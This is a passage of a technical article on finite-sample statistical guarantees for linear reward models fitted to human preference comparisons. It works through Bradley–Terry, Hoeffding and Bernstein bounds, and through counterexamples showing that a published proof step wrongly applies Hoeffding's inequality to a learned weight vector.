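# Finite-sample guarantees for reward models learned from human comparisons

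## The reward model, its loss and the gaps to be bounded

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's response to a prompt, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a large language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good response, so developers estimate the reward from comparisons, in which a person says which of two responses or behaviours is better. Comparing is easier than scoring. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the better of two.

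Developers always fit a reward model to a finite number of comparisons. If they had hired the same raters for another week, they would have collected different comparisons and fitted a somewhat different model. With unlimited comparisons, they would have arrived at one particular reward model. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that gives an explicit bound, for a given number n of comparisons, on how far the fitted model might be from that one. The simplest such theorems concern rewards that are weighted sums of features, and an example with three features is enough to set them up.

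### One comparison

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. Response B suggests saying that you were busy. Suppose that three features describe each response: courtesy, concreteness and brevity. Response A has the feature values (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and response B has (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

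A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With the weight vector w = (1.5, 1, 0.5), response A gets 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.75 and response B gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65, a difference of 1.1. Subtracting the features first gives the same result. The feature difference is x = (0.6, 0.4, −0.4), and w·x = 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.1, so from here on the features enter only through x.

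The Bradley–Terry model turns this difference into a probability. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s for ranking chess players. It is the assumption that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(w·x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here σ(1.1) = 0.75, so three raters in four should pick the courteous answer. If the rewards were equal, half of them should. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the courteous answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, interprets differences in its reward model's output the same way.

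Zeng and colleagues derive this S-shaped function from a model of noisy perception. A rater perceives the reward of each response plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. Under this model, the quarter of raters who choose B do so because of these random errors, not because they misread the instructions.

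### The loss and the two minimisers

Write y = +1 if the rater prefers the first response and y = −1 if the rater prefers the second. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the Bradley–Terry probability of whichever label the rater gives is σ(y w·x). The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss(w; x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

In the example, the loss is 0.287 if the rater picks A and 1.387 if the rater picks B, because the model assigns B a lower probability.

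Now take n comparisons (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The empirical loss is the average over them,

L̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)),

and the expected loss L(w) is the average of the same quantity over the whole distribution from which the comparisons come. Anyone with the data can compute L̂(w). Nobody can compute L(w), because that would take the whole distribution.

The empirical minimiser ŵ is the weight vector of length at most B with the lowest empirical loss. The true minimiser w* is the one with the lowest expected loss under the same limit. If several vectors tie, any of them will do. Choosing ŵ this way is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss. Much of the difficulty in the proofs arises because ŵ depends on the particular batch of labels, while w* does not.

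If the labels are independent, minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of the whole set of labels is then the product of the terms σ(yᵢ w·xᵢ). Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into the sum of the losses, and dividing by n does not move the minimum. So ŵ is the weight vector, within the length limit, that makes the observed labels most probable. Zhao describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Some authors, including Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, minimise the sum instead of the mean, which gives the same estimator but loss values n times larger.

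Zhu and colleagues also use their starred symbol for something slightly different, the weight vector that generated the labels. The two meanings agree when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights inside the length limit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, up to a constant that does not depend on the weights, the expected loss is a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' actual preference probabilities and the model's. That divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they coincide, so the generating weights minimize the expected loss. When the model is wrong, w* gives the best available approximation as measured by this divergence.

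### The range of the loss

The running example from here on has feature differences x of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most B = 2. The comparison of A and B fits: its x has length 0.82 and its w has length 1.87. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·x cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so it lies between −2 and 2. The loss therefore lies between

log(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.127 and log(1 + exp(2)) = 2.127.

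The interval's width is exactly 2. Because 1 + exp(t) = exp(t) · (1 + exp(−t)), log(1 + exp(t)) and log(1 + exp(−t)) always differ by t. With a weight vector of length 2, the loss can range over the whole interval. Shorter vectors give a narrower range, and at w = 0 every comparison has the same loss, log 2 ≈ 0.693.

Because of the limit on length, no weight vector in the example can assign a preference probability above σ(2) ≈ 0.88, even to a pair on which all raters agree. But some limit is necessary. Without one, if every label in a data set pointed the same way, the empirical loss would keep falling as the weights grew and would have no minimiser. The limit also bounds the loss, which the standard proofs require. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work with general reward functions and instead bound the loss by capping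 the logarithm at a large value.

### Three gaps

"The learned reward is close to the true one" can mean at least three things, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the others. A small data set shows how they differ. Suppose that 20 raters all see the same pair of responses, which differ in a single feature, with x = 1. The weight vector is then just a number between −2 and 2. In the whole population 70% prefer the first response, but in the sample 16 of the 20 do, or 80%.

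The true minimiser is the log-odds in the population, w* = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and the empirical minimiser is the log-odds in the sample, ŵ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The losses at ŵ are L(ŵ) = 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 1.609 = 0.639 and L̂(ŵ) = 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between expected and empirical loss at one w | L(w) − L̂(w) | 0 at w = 0; 0.085 at w*; 0.139 at ŵ |
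| Excess loss of ŵ | L(ŵ) − L(w*) | 0.028 |
| Distance between the weights | ‖ŵ − w*‖ | 0.539 |

The gap at one w measures how far the loss computed on the data is from the expected loss at that weight vector. It can be large even when ŵ is excellent. It also depends on w, and in this example it equals 0.1 times w. Excess loss measures how much worse ŵ predicts than w*, as the difference between their expected losses. It is never negative, whereas the gap at one w can be positive or negative.

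The distance between the weights measures error in the reward itself and is the strictest of the three gaps. The expected loss is flat near its minimum, so excess loss shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. This is why the excess loss can be 0.028 even when the weights are off by more than half a unit.

The literature contains theorems of each type, sometimes in the same paper. Barreto and colleagues first bound the gap for a single preference predictor. In a separate proposition, they bound the excess loss of the fitted predictor, with an extra term for the size of the class of predictors. The main estimation lemma of Zhu and colleagues bounds a distance between weights.

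### What comparisons cannot identify

The distance between weights can stay large however many comparisons there are. In a two-feature example from Zhu and colleagues, raters only ever compare two responses, one with features (1, 1) and the other with (1, 0). The feature difference x is (0, 1) up to sign, so the first weight does not affect the loss. Within the running example's limit of 2, the weight vectors (1.7, 1) and (−1.7, 1) have exactly the same loss on every comparison but lie 3.4 apart. The design matrix Σ, the average of x times its transpose, has only one non-zero entry here, which belongs to the second feature. Zhu and colleagues weight distance by Σ (plus a small correction term) so that errors in directions the comparisons never covered count for little.

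No comparison data can determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same constant to both leaves their difference, and therefore the Bradley–Terry probability, unchanged. Zhao proves the slightly stronger result that this holds even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. In the linear case, a fourth feature such as the length of the student's question would have the same value for A and B, so its entry in x would be zero and no number of comparisons could determine its weight. A reward of 3 on one prompt and a reward of 1 on another therefore cannot be compared from such data alone.

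Authors remove the ambiguity by convention. Zeng and colleagues suppose that the reward of one reference response is known. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that demonstrations written by its labellers scored zero on average. When the items form a fixed list with one score each, x has a +1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. For this case, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. Even then, the comparisons have to link the items. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical condition is that the graph of comparisons be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Zhu and colleagues apply the sum-to-zero rule to the weights of arbitrary features. The rule is harmless for a fixed list, but with arbitrary features the comparisons may well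 determine the sum of the weights, and the rule then excludes reward functions that the data could have supported. The running example does not impose this rule.

Doubling all the weights changes the probabilities, so comparisons do carry information about the size of w, under the convention that σ has no extra temperature parameter.

### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

No theorem can guarantee a good ŵ from every possible data set, because a sample can be unrepresentative. For example, all 20 raters might come from the 30% minority. The guarantees therefore hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability is over the random draw of the data. The running example uses δ = 0.05, so if one repeatedly collected n new comparisons and fitted a new ŵ each time, the inequality would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions.

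When 70% of the population prefers the first response, the number of the 20 sampled raters who prefer it falls between 10 and 18 with probability 0.975. In all those cases the sample share is within 0.2 of the true share, so the gap at w* is at most 0.2 × 0.847 = 0.17. The statement "with probability at least 0.95, the gap at w* is at most 0.17" is therefore true of the procedure, where the probability is over random samples of raters. Once a particular sample is drawn, the gap is fixed. It is 0.085 for the sample in which 16 raters chose the first response. Similarly, δ is not the probability that w* lies far from ŵ given the observed labels, because that probability would require a prior distribution over weights.

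Papers differ in what they treat as random. In the basic setting, each comparison is an independent draw of a prompt, two responses and a label. Zhu and colleagues hold the compared pairs fixed and treat only the labels as random, so their lemma concerns the pairs that raters saw. Barreto and colleagues first draw a rater, who then labels several prompts, so labels from the same rater are dependent.

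### Where the linear case applies

Large reward models are neural networks, and the most common design, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs one number. That layer is a linear reward in the sense used here, and its features are the network's internal activations. In *CRISP* (2026), for example, the reward is w·h + b, where h is the network's internal state at the last token of the text. (The constant b cancels in every comparison.) But *CRISP* trained the whole network along with w, so the features moved during training. Theorems about linear rewards describe a simpler procedure, in which the features stay fixed and only the last layer learns. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT did not work this way and say they fix the features to simplify the analysis.

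Some systems come close to it. To adapt a reward model to a new user, Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and learn only the coefficients of a linear combination from that user's comparisons. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze it, and fitted linear layers on 30,720 features for the smaller of their two models and 49,152 for the larger. However, they fitted those layers to scores from other AI models rather than to comparisons. The 9,400 pairs of responses used to fit the linear layers also came from the same 95,017 pairs that had been used to train the network. A theorem that treats x as fixed in advance, or as a fresh draw from a distribution, does not cover features already fitted to the same data.

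## Proofs about one weight vector fixed in advance

With 20 raters and a single pair of responses, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a misleading sample. Real data sets contain thousands of different pairs from an unknown distribution. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) still bounds the gap between empirical and expected loss, provided the weight vector was fixed before anyone saw the labels. The bound can be calculated from just the number of comparisons and the range of the loss.

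Suppose a developer chooses w = (1.5, 1, 0.5) because courtesy seems to matter most, before collecting n independent comparisons. Let Dᵢ be the loss of w on comparison i minus its expected loss L(w). Each Dᵢ has mean zero, and their average is L̂(w) − L(w), which is the gap up to sign. Let R be the width of the interval that contains the loss, so R = 2 in the running example. The proof bounds the probability that the average deviation is at least some value t.

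### Markov's inequality, applied to an exponential

Markov's inequality concerns a random quantity U that is never negative. For any c > 0,

P(U ≥ c) ≤ E[U] / c,

where E denotes the mean. The reason is short: U is at least c whenever the event happens and at least 0 otherwise, so its mean is at least c times the probability of the event.

Markov's inequality is weak on its own. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, applies it to ten tosses of a fair coin. The mean number of heads is 5, so the chance of eight or more heads is at most 5/8. The true chance is 56/1,024, or about 0.055.

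The bound improves greatly when U is an exponential of the sum. For any s > 0, the average deviation is at least t exactly when exp(s ΣDᵢ) is at least exp(snt). Markov's inequality then gives

P(average deviation ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(s ΣDᵢ)].

Textbooks call this step Chernoff's method. It leaves s free, so we can choose the value that gives the tightest bound. It also turns a sum into a product, which is easy to handle when the comparisons are independent. For the ten coins, the final inequality gives a bound of 0.165 instead of 0.625.

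### Hoeffding's lemma

The next step bounds the contribution of a single comparison. Hoeffding's lemma says that if D has mean zero and lies in an interval of width R, then for every s

E[exp(sD)] ≤ exp(s²R²/8).

Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove it by studying the function ψ(s) = ln E[exp(sD)]. This function is zero at s = 0, and its slope there is the mean of D, which is also zero. Its second derivative at s is the variance D would have if we multiplied the probability of each value d by exp(sd) and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

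After this reweighting, the variable still lies in an interval of width R, so every value is within R/2 of the midpoint. The mean squared distance from the midpoint is then at most R²/4, and so is the variance, because the variance never exceeds the mean squared distance from any fixed point. The second derivative of ψ is therefore at most R²/4. Since ψ and its slope are both zero at s = 0, integrating twice gives ψ(s) ≤ s²R²/8, which is the lemma.

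Sutherland (2023), in *Concentration Inequalities*, gives this proof and a second one, but admits to not knowing a fully satisfying proof. The second uses the fact that an exponential curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points, so for a given mean, E[exp(sD)] is largest when the variable takes only its two extreme values. For example, if the variable equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, E[exp(sD)] is 1.54 at s = 1, and the lemma's bound is 1.65. Rigollet and Hütter note that the constant in the lemma is the best possible for this variable.

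### Independence and the choice of exponent

When the comparisons are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means. Each of the n factors is at most exp(s²R²/8), so

P(average deviation ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt + ns²R²/8).

This holds for every positive s. The exponent is a parabola in s with its lowest point at s = 4t/R², where it equals −2nt²/R². The same argument applied to −Dᵢ covers deviations in the other direction. By the union bound (the probability that either event happens is at most the sum of the two probabilities),

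P(|L̂(w) − L(w)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²).

To get a guarantee with failure probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L̂(w) − L(w)| ≤ R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Scott and Zimmer (2014), in *Hoeffding's Inequality*, give almost the same proof for the error rate of a single classifier. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs of both the lemma and the inequality.

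For the 20 raters, the loss at w* = 0.847 takes two values that differ by 0.847, so R = 0.847 and the formula gives a gap of at most 0.26, compared with 0.17 from the binomial calculation. Some looseness is unavoidable because the formula has to hold for every distribution on the interval, while the binomial calculation used the true one. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that Hoeffding's bounds were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them.

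### How many comparisons a given gap takes

In the running example R = 2 and δ = 0.05, so ln(2/δ) = ln 40 = 3.689. With 1,000 comparisons the bound is

2 × √(3.689 / 2,000) = 0.086.

The bound falls to 0.027 at 10,000 comparisons and to 0.0086 at 100,000. At 1,000 comparisons, it is about three times the excess loss in the 20-rater example.

Solving for n gives n = R² ln(2/δ) / (2t²). A gap of 0.01 therefore requires 4 × 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 74,000 comparisons. The table gives n for other gaps and failure probabilities.

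| Failure probability δ | Gap 0.02 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18,400 | 73,800 | 295,100 |
| 0.001 | 38,000 | 152,000 | 608,100 |
| 0.000001 | 72,500 | 290,200 | 1,160,700 |

Halving the gap t takes four times as many comparisons n, because the exponent depends on n and t only through nt². Independent errors partly cancel when added, so the standard deviation of the sum of n errors grows like √n, and that of their average shrinks like 1/√n.

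A better proof would not change this rate. By the central limit theorem, the gap for a large sample is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. It therefore exceeds 1.96σ/√n about one time in twenty. For a loss with range 2, σ is at most 1, which gives 0.062 at 1,000 comparisons. Hoeffding's 0.086 is 39% above that, so a tighter bound could improve on it only a little in this worst case, but much more when σ is well below 1.

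Reducing the allowed failure probability δ from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 3.9, slightly less than halving the gap does. The increase is this small because the number depends on δ only through its logarithm, which comes from the exponential in the proof.

Chebyshev's inequality, which comes from applying Markov's inequality to the squared deviation, bounds the gap by σ/√n times 1/√δ, with no such logarithm. Sutherland calculates that as δ goes from 0.01 to 0.00001, the factor 1/√δ rises from 10 to 316, while the corresponding factor for a normal variable rises only from 3.0 to 4.8. In the running example with σ = 1, Chebyshev's inequality requires 200,000 comparisons for a gap of 0.01 at δ = 0.05, and ten billion at δ = 0.000001. It has to allow for distributions that on rare occasions produce an enormous value, which a bounded loss rules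 out.

A developer may only need to know that the expected loss is not much higher than the measured one. This one-sided guarantee doesn't require adding two probabilities, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ), and bounding the gap by 0.01 takes about 60,000 comparisons instead of 74,000.

### The range of the loss

The proof uses the assumption of a bounded loss in Hoeffding's lemma, which relies on the fact that a loss with a range of width R has variance at most R²/4. For the logistic loss, the limits on the lengths of w and x bound the loss to a range of width B. The guaranteed gap is therefore proportional to B, and the number of comparisons needed for a given gap is proportional to B².

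That makes an expressive model expensive. With B = 1, about 18,400 comparisons suffice for a gap of 0.01, but the model cannot assign any preference a probability above 0.73. A model that can express 99% agreement among raters needs B to be at least ln 99 = 4.6, which takes about 389,000 comparisons. (For one particular w, its own length can stand in for B. The vector (1.5, 1, 0.5) has length 1.87 and needs about 64,600.)

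The proof makes no assumption about how raters choose, so the labels need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The inequality also holds for a weight vector that predicts badly.

Nor do the comparisons need to share one distribution or one range. Hoeffding's inequality, as Seldin and others state it, allows a separate range Rᵢ for each term, and the average of the Rᵢ² takes the place of R². This helps when the pairs are fixed and only the labels are random, as in the analysis of Zhu and colleagues. The loss on comparison i can then take just two values, which differ by |w·xᵢ|, so Rᵢ² = (w·xᵢ)². The average of these squares is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the design matrix of the n comparisons. The guarantee becomes

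|L̂(w) − L(w)| ≤ √(wᵀΣw) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The number of comparisons needed now depends on the typical reward difference instead of the largest possible one. If the root mean square of the reward differences is 0.5, a gap of 0.01 requires about 4,600 comparisons, a sixteenth of the earlier figure. But L(w) now means the expected loss over fresh labels for these same pairs.

### Bernstein's inequality

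Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a loss that jumps between the two ends of its range as for one that hardly varies. Rigollet and Hütter describe this as a drawback of its generality. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals, reports the same drawback, with intervals that stay very wide even when the variance is very low.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state it for sums. Dividing by n gives the version for averages:

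P(|L̂(w) − L(w)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2σ² + (2/3)at)),

where σ² is the variance of the loss and a is an upper limit on |Dᵢ|.

Their proof differs from Hoeffding's mainly in the bound on a single factor. Expand exp(sD) as a power series. The linear term has mean zero, and for k ≥ 2 the mean of |D|ᵏ is at most aᵏ⁻²σ², because all but two of the k factors are at most a. Summing the series gives

E[exp(sD)] ≤ 1 + (σ²/a²)(exp(sa) − 1 − sa).

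For small s, the right-hand side is roughly 1 + s²σ²/2. Hoeffding's lemma gives roughly 1 + s²R²/8, which is the same expression with the actual variance σ² replaced by its largest possible value, R²/4.

For a case where this matters, suppose that w·x = 2 on every comparison and that 99% of raters pick the response that w favours. The loss is then at the bottom of its range for those raters and at the top for the rest, so Hoeffding's inequality still needs 74,000 comparisons for a gap of 0.01. But the variance is only 2² × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0396, and no deviation exceeds 1.98. Bernstein's inequality needs

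3.689 × (2 × 0.0396 + (2/3) × 1.98 × 0.01) / 0.01² ≈ 3,400

comparisons, fewer by a factor of 22. With 10,000 comparisons it guarantees a gap of 0.0057, where Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 0.027.

The advantage of Bernstein's inequality over Hoeffding's shrinks as raters disagree more. If 88% of them agree with w's prediction, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when w·x = 2, the variance is 0.42 and Bernstein's inequality needs about 31,400 comparisons. If they split evenly, the variance reaches its maximum of 1 and Bernstein's inequality needs 74,024, slightly more than Hoeffding's 73,778.

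There is a practical catch: nobody knows σ². Scott and Zimmer make the point for classifiers, whose variance depends on the unknown error rate. One cannot simply insert the sample variance, either. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) warns that the resulting interval is not always valid. Maurer and Pontil published a valid version in 2009, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which pays for the substitution with a larger correction term. For a loss with range R and sample variance V, its two-sided form is

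|L̂(w) − L(w)| ≤ √(2V ln(4/δ)/n) + 7R ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

At 99% agreement, a sample of 10,000 with V = 0.0396 gives a bound of 0.0059 + 0.0020 = 0.0079. This is looser than the bound for a known variance, but still less than a third of Hoeffding's.

The correction term dominates in small samples. In the running example, it alone exceeds Hoeffding's entire bound for any n up to 58, so at those sizes the empirical version is looser even if every loss in the sample is identical. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the general condition and compares the bounds in experiments on language model outputs. The empirical version was tighter on 40.7% of all candidate sets of outputs, many of which were small or highly variable, and on 50 of the 51 finally selected sets where Hoeffding's bound could certify the result.

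*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) presents a different refinement, by Berend and Kontorovich, which keeps Hoeffding's structure and uses the position of the mean within the interval. It has a similar limitation, because the mean is L(w), the unknown quantity.

### Independent draws and a fixed w

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's proofs both use independence to replace the mean of a product with the product of the means. If all n labels were copies of a single label, their average would be no more reliable than that label, however large n was. Milder forms of dependence need separate proofs.

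The earlier statement that each Dᵢ has mean zero depends on w being fixed. A fresh comparison has expected loss L(w) at any w chosen without reference to it. The developer may choose w by intuition or take it from an older project. The developer may also fit w to one batch of comparisons and measure its loss on a separate batch, because w is already fixed when the second batch arrives.

The true minimiser w* also counts as fixed in advance because it does not depend on the sample, even though its value is unknown. So when n is 10,000, L̂(w*) is within 0.027 of L(w*) with probability at least 0.95. The same argument does not cover ŵ, because the developer chooses it for its low loss on these labels.

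## Why the bound does not carry over to the learned weight vector

Developers want a guarantee about ŵ because they deploy it. A short proof that seems to extend Hoeffding's inequality to ŵ contains an invalid step. The proof has appeared in published work on learning rewards from people.

### The short proof

Split the excess loss into three differences:

L(ŵ) − L(w*) = [L(ŵ) − L̂(ŵ)] + [L̂(ŵ) − L̂(w*)] + [L̂(w*) − L(w*)].

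The middle difference is never positive, because ŵ has the lowest empirical loss of all allowed vectors, including w*. That leaves the gap at ŵ and the gap at w*. The short proof applies the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each of them with failure probability δ/2, which gives the limit

t = R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

By the union bound, both gaps are at most t with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess loss is then at most 2t, twice the bound for a single vector. In the running example, 2t is 0.172 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.054 with 10,000.

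The result looks too good because the formula does not include the number of features. It implies that a model with a million freely adjustable weights would need no more comparisons than a model with three.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument with a different kind of label. A person gives each episode one of K scores instead of comparing two episodes. Lemma 1 concerns the weights fitted to those scores, and its proof in the appendix applies Hoeffding's inequality to the loss at w* and again to the loss at ŵ, then combines the two events with a union bound. This argument does not depend on the labels being scores, and replacing them with comparisons gives the proof above. The lemma also bounds the distance between the two weight vectors, which takes a separate argument.

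### Sound at w*, unsound at ŵ

The step at w* is correct because w* counts as fixed in advance. The union bound is also correct because it holds for any events, dependent or not.

Both facts that Hoeffding's proof relies on can fail at ŵ. Sutherland (2025) explains the problem with independence in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*. The choice of ŵ depends on all n comparisons, so its loss on one comparison depends on the others, and the mean of the product no longer equals the product of the means.

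The deviations also stop having mean zero, and the error always goes in the same direction. Since ŵ minimises the empirical loss and w* minimises the expected loss,

E[L̂(ŵ)] ≤ E[L̂(w*)] = L(w*) ≤ E[L(ŵ)].

On average, then, the training loss of ŵ (its empirical loss on the comparisons used to fit it) is no higher than the lowest expected loss of any allowed vector. In the earlier example of 20 raters, the training loss was 0.500, the lowest expected loss was 0.611, and the expected loss of ŵ was 0.639.

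A data set is misleading for a weight vector w if it makes w look better than it is by more than t. For any fixed w, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the misleading data sets have a total probability of at most 2.5%. But each w has its own misleading data sets. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on why neural networks predict well on new data, uses this picture to explain what Hoeffding's inequality does not cover. The data set determines ŵ, and it may well be one that is misleading for that particular vector. The short proof gives this event a probability of at most 2.5%, as if ŵ were fixed. But ŵ could be any allowed vector, so covering the event takes the union of the misleading data sets for all of them. Sutherland starts from that union to derive a uniform bound, one that holds for all allowed vectors at once.

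The mistake is easy to overlook, partly because the short proof sometimes reaches a true conclusion. When all raters see the same pair of responses, there is only one number to learn, and the gap at w is w times the difference between the sample share and the population share. The gap is therefore largest in size at w = 2 and w = −2. The value w = 2 can be fixed in advance, and a two-sided bound there also holds for every other vector, including ŵ, even though ŵ is chosen after seeing the labels.

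### A counterexample with a million features

Suppose instead that there are a million features, and that the two responses in any comparison differ in exactly one of them, by 1. Each x is then one of a million coordinate directions, all equally likely. The raters choose between the responses by flipping a coin. Each weight may lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

The reward difference w·x is now one weight, so the loss still has a range of 2. For any vector fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.086 with 1,000 comparisons. Since the labels are coin flips, no vector predicts better than w* = 0, whose expected loss is log 2 = 0.693.

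About three in five samples of 1,000 comparisons contain no repeated direction, and most of the others contain only one. Minimising the empirical loss gives each sampled direction a weight of 2 or −2 in ŵ, whichever agrees with its one label. The loss on every training comparison is then 0.127, the lowest value possible, but the expected loss of ŵ is at least 0.693, as it is for every other vector. The gap is therefore at least 0.566, more than six times the limit in the short proof, and it occurs in practically every sample rather than in one out of twenty.

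In a sample without repeats, the training losses of ŵ are all identical, so they are trivially independent. The short proof fails here only because these losses have the wrong mean.

The final bound on the excess loss can also fail. Whether it does depends on the 999,000 weights for directions outside the sample, which do not affect the training loss. If these weights are all zero, ŵ is nearly as good as w*. If each is 2 or −2, ŵ is still an empirical minimiser, but its excess loss is 0.434, which exceeds the short proof's bound of 0.172.

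With only 1,000 directions, leaving the untouched weights at zero doesn't help, and the excess loss is about 0.21. A direction then appears once on average, a little over a third of the directions never appear, and ŵ still fits most of its coin flips as if they were real preferences.

| Directions | Limit on the weights | Untouched weights | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap at ŵ | Excess loss |
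|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | each within ±2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.694 | 0.567 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | each within ±2 | 2 or −2 | 0.127 | 1.127 | 1.000 | 0.434 |
| 1,000 | each within ±2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | whole vector of length at most 2 | 0 | 0.662 | 0.693 | 0.031 | under 0.0001 |

The last row restores the limit of the running example, under which the length of the whole vector is at most 2. The vector must spread that length over 1,000 directions, which leaves a weight of 0.063 for each, and the gap falls to 0.031, well within 0.086. But the short proof does not establish this, because it uses only the range of the loss, which is the same in all four rows. A valid proof has to use the limit on length in some other way.

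In the first row, the training loss of ŵ is far from its expected loss on new comparisons, yet ŵ is almost as good as the best vector. A large gap between the two losses therefore does not imply a large excess loss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists several constructions in which learning succeeds although no uniform bound holds, including some in high-dimensional linear classification and regression.

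Real models can also memorise random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The network fitted all 50,000 training labels, so its training error was zero. On the test images it did no better than chance, which with ten classes means an error of about 90%. The short proof, applied to the error rate, would allow a gap of 0.6 percentage points between training and test error.

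The error probably does limited damage to Elahi and colleagues' paper. The counterexample refutes a step in their proof, but the lemma may still be true. With a fixed number of features and bounded weights, a uniform bound could replace the step at ŵ, usually with a larger constant that grows with the number of features. Their simulations do not depend on the proof. No correction seems to have appeared. They posted the preprint on 20 April 2025 and revised it twice within five days, and its record listed no later version in September 2025. The paper's proceedings page carried no correction notice in June 2026.

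### The same step with a set of rewards

The invalid step can also occur without a minimiser. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a single best-fitting reward. A reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of a state and an action, and the reward of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is a discounted sum of those numbers. The error of a reward on a comparison is the rejected trajectory's reward minus the preferred one's. The method keeps every reward whose error is at most some tolerance on all n comparisons.

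Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the chance that the error of a reward in this set reaches the tolerance on a new comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, this chance is supposed to be at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which is 3.9% for n = 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05.

To prove the theorem, Kim and colleagues define a variable that equals 1 when the error reaches the tolerance and 0 otherwise. They take its average over the n comparisons to be zero, because every reward in the set satisfies all n constraints. Then they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between this average and its mean. The inequality would apply if the reward were fixed before the labels were collected, but here the labels determine which rewards are in the set, and the average is zero only because of that selection.

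The coin-flip example applies here too. Suppose there are a million pairs of one-step trajectories, no state or action appears in more than one pair, and the tolerance is 0.5. In each pair that raters compared, one possible reward gives 1 to the preferred trajectory and −1 to the rejected one, or 0 to both if two raters disagreed. In every other pair, it gives 1 to one trajectory and −1 to the other, chosen arbitrarily. This reward satisfies every constraint, so it is in the set. On a fresh comparison its error is 2 about half the time, whereas the theorem allows 3.9%. The theorem's assumptions permit raters who flip coins, because they permit any preference probability that never falls as the reward difference rises.

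The proof of the paper's main theorem on demonstrations also treats the chosen reward as fixed. This matters less there, because that bound already grows with the number of states and actions, and covering all possible rewards would change only its constants.

### Fresh comparisons

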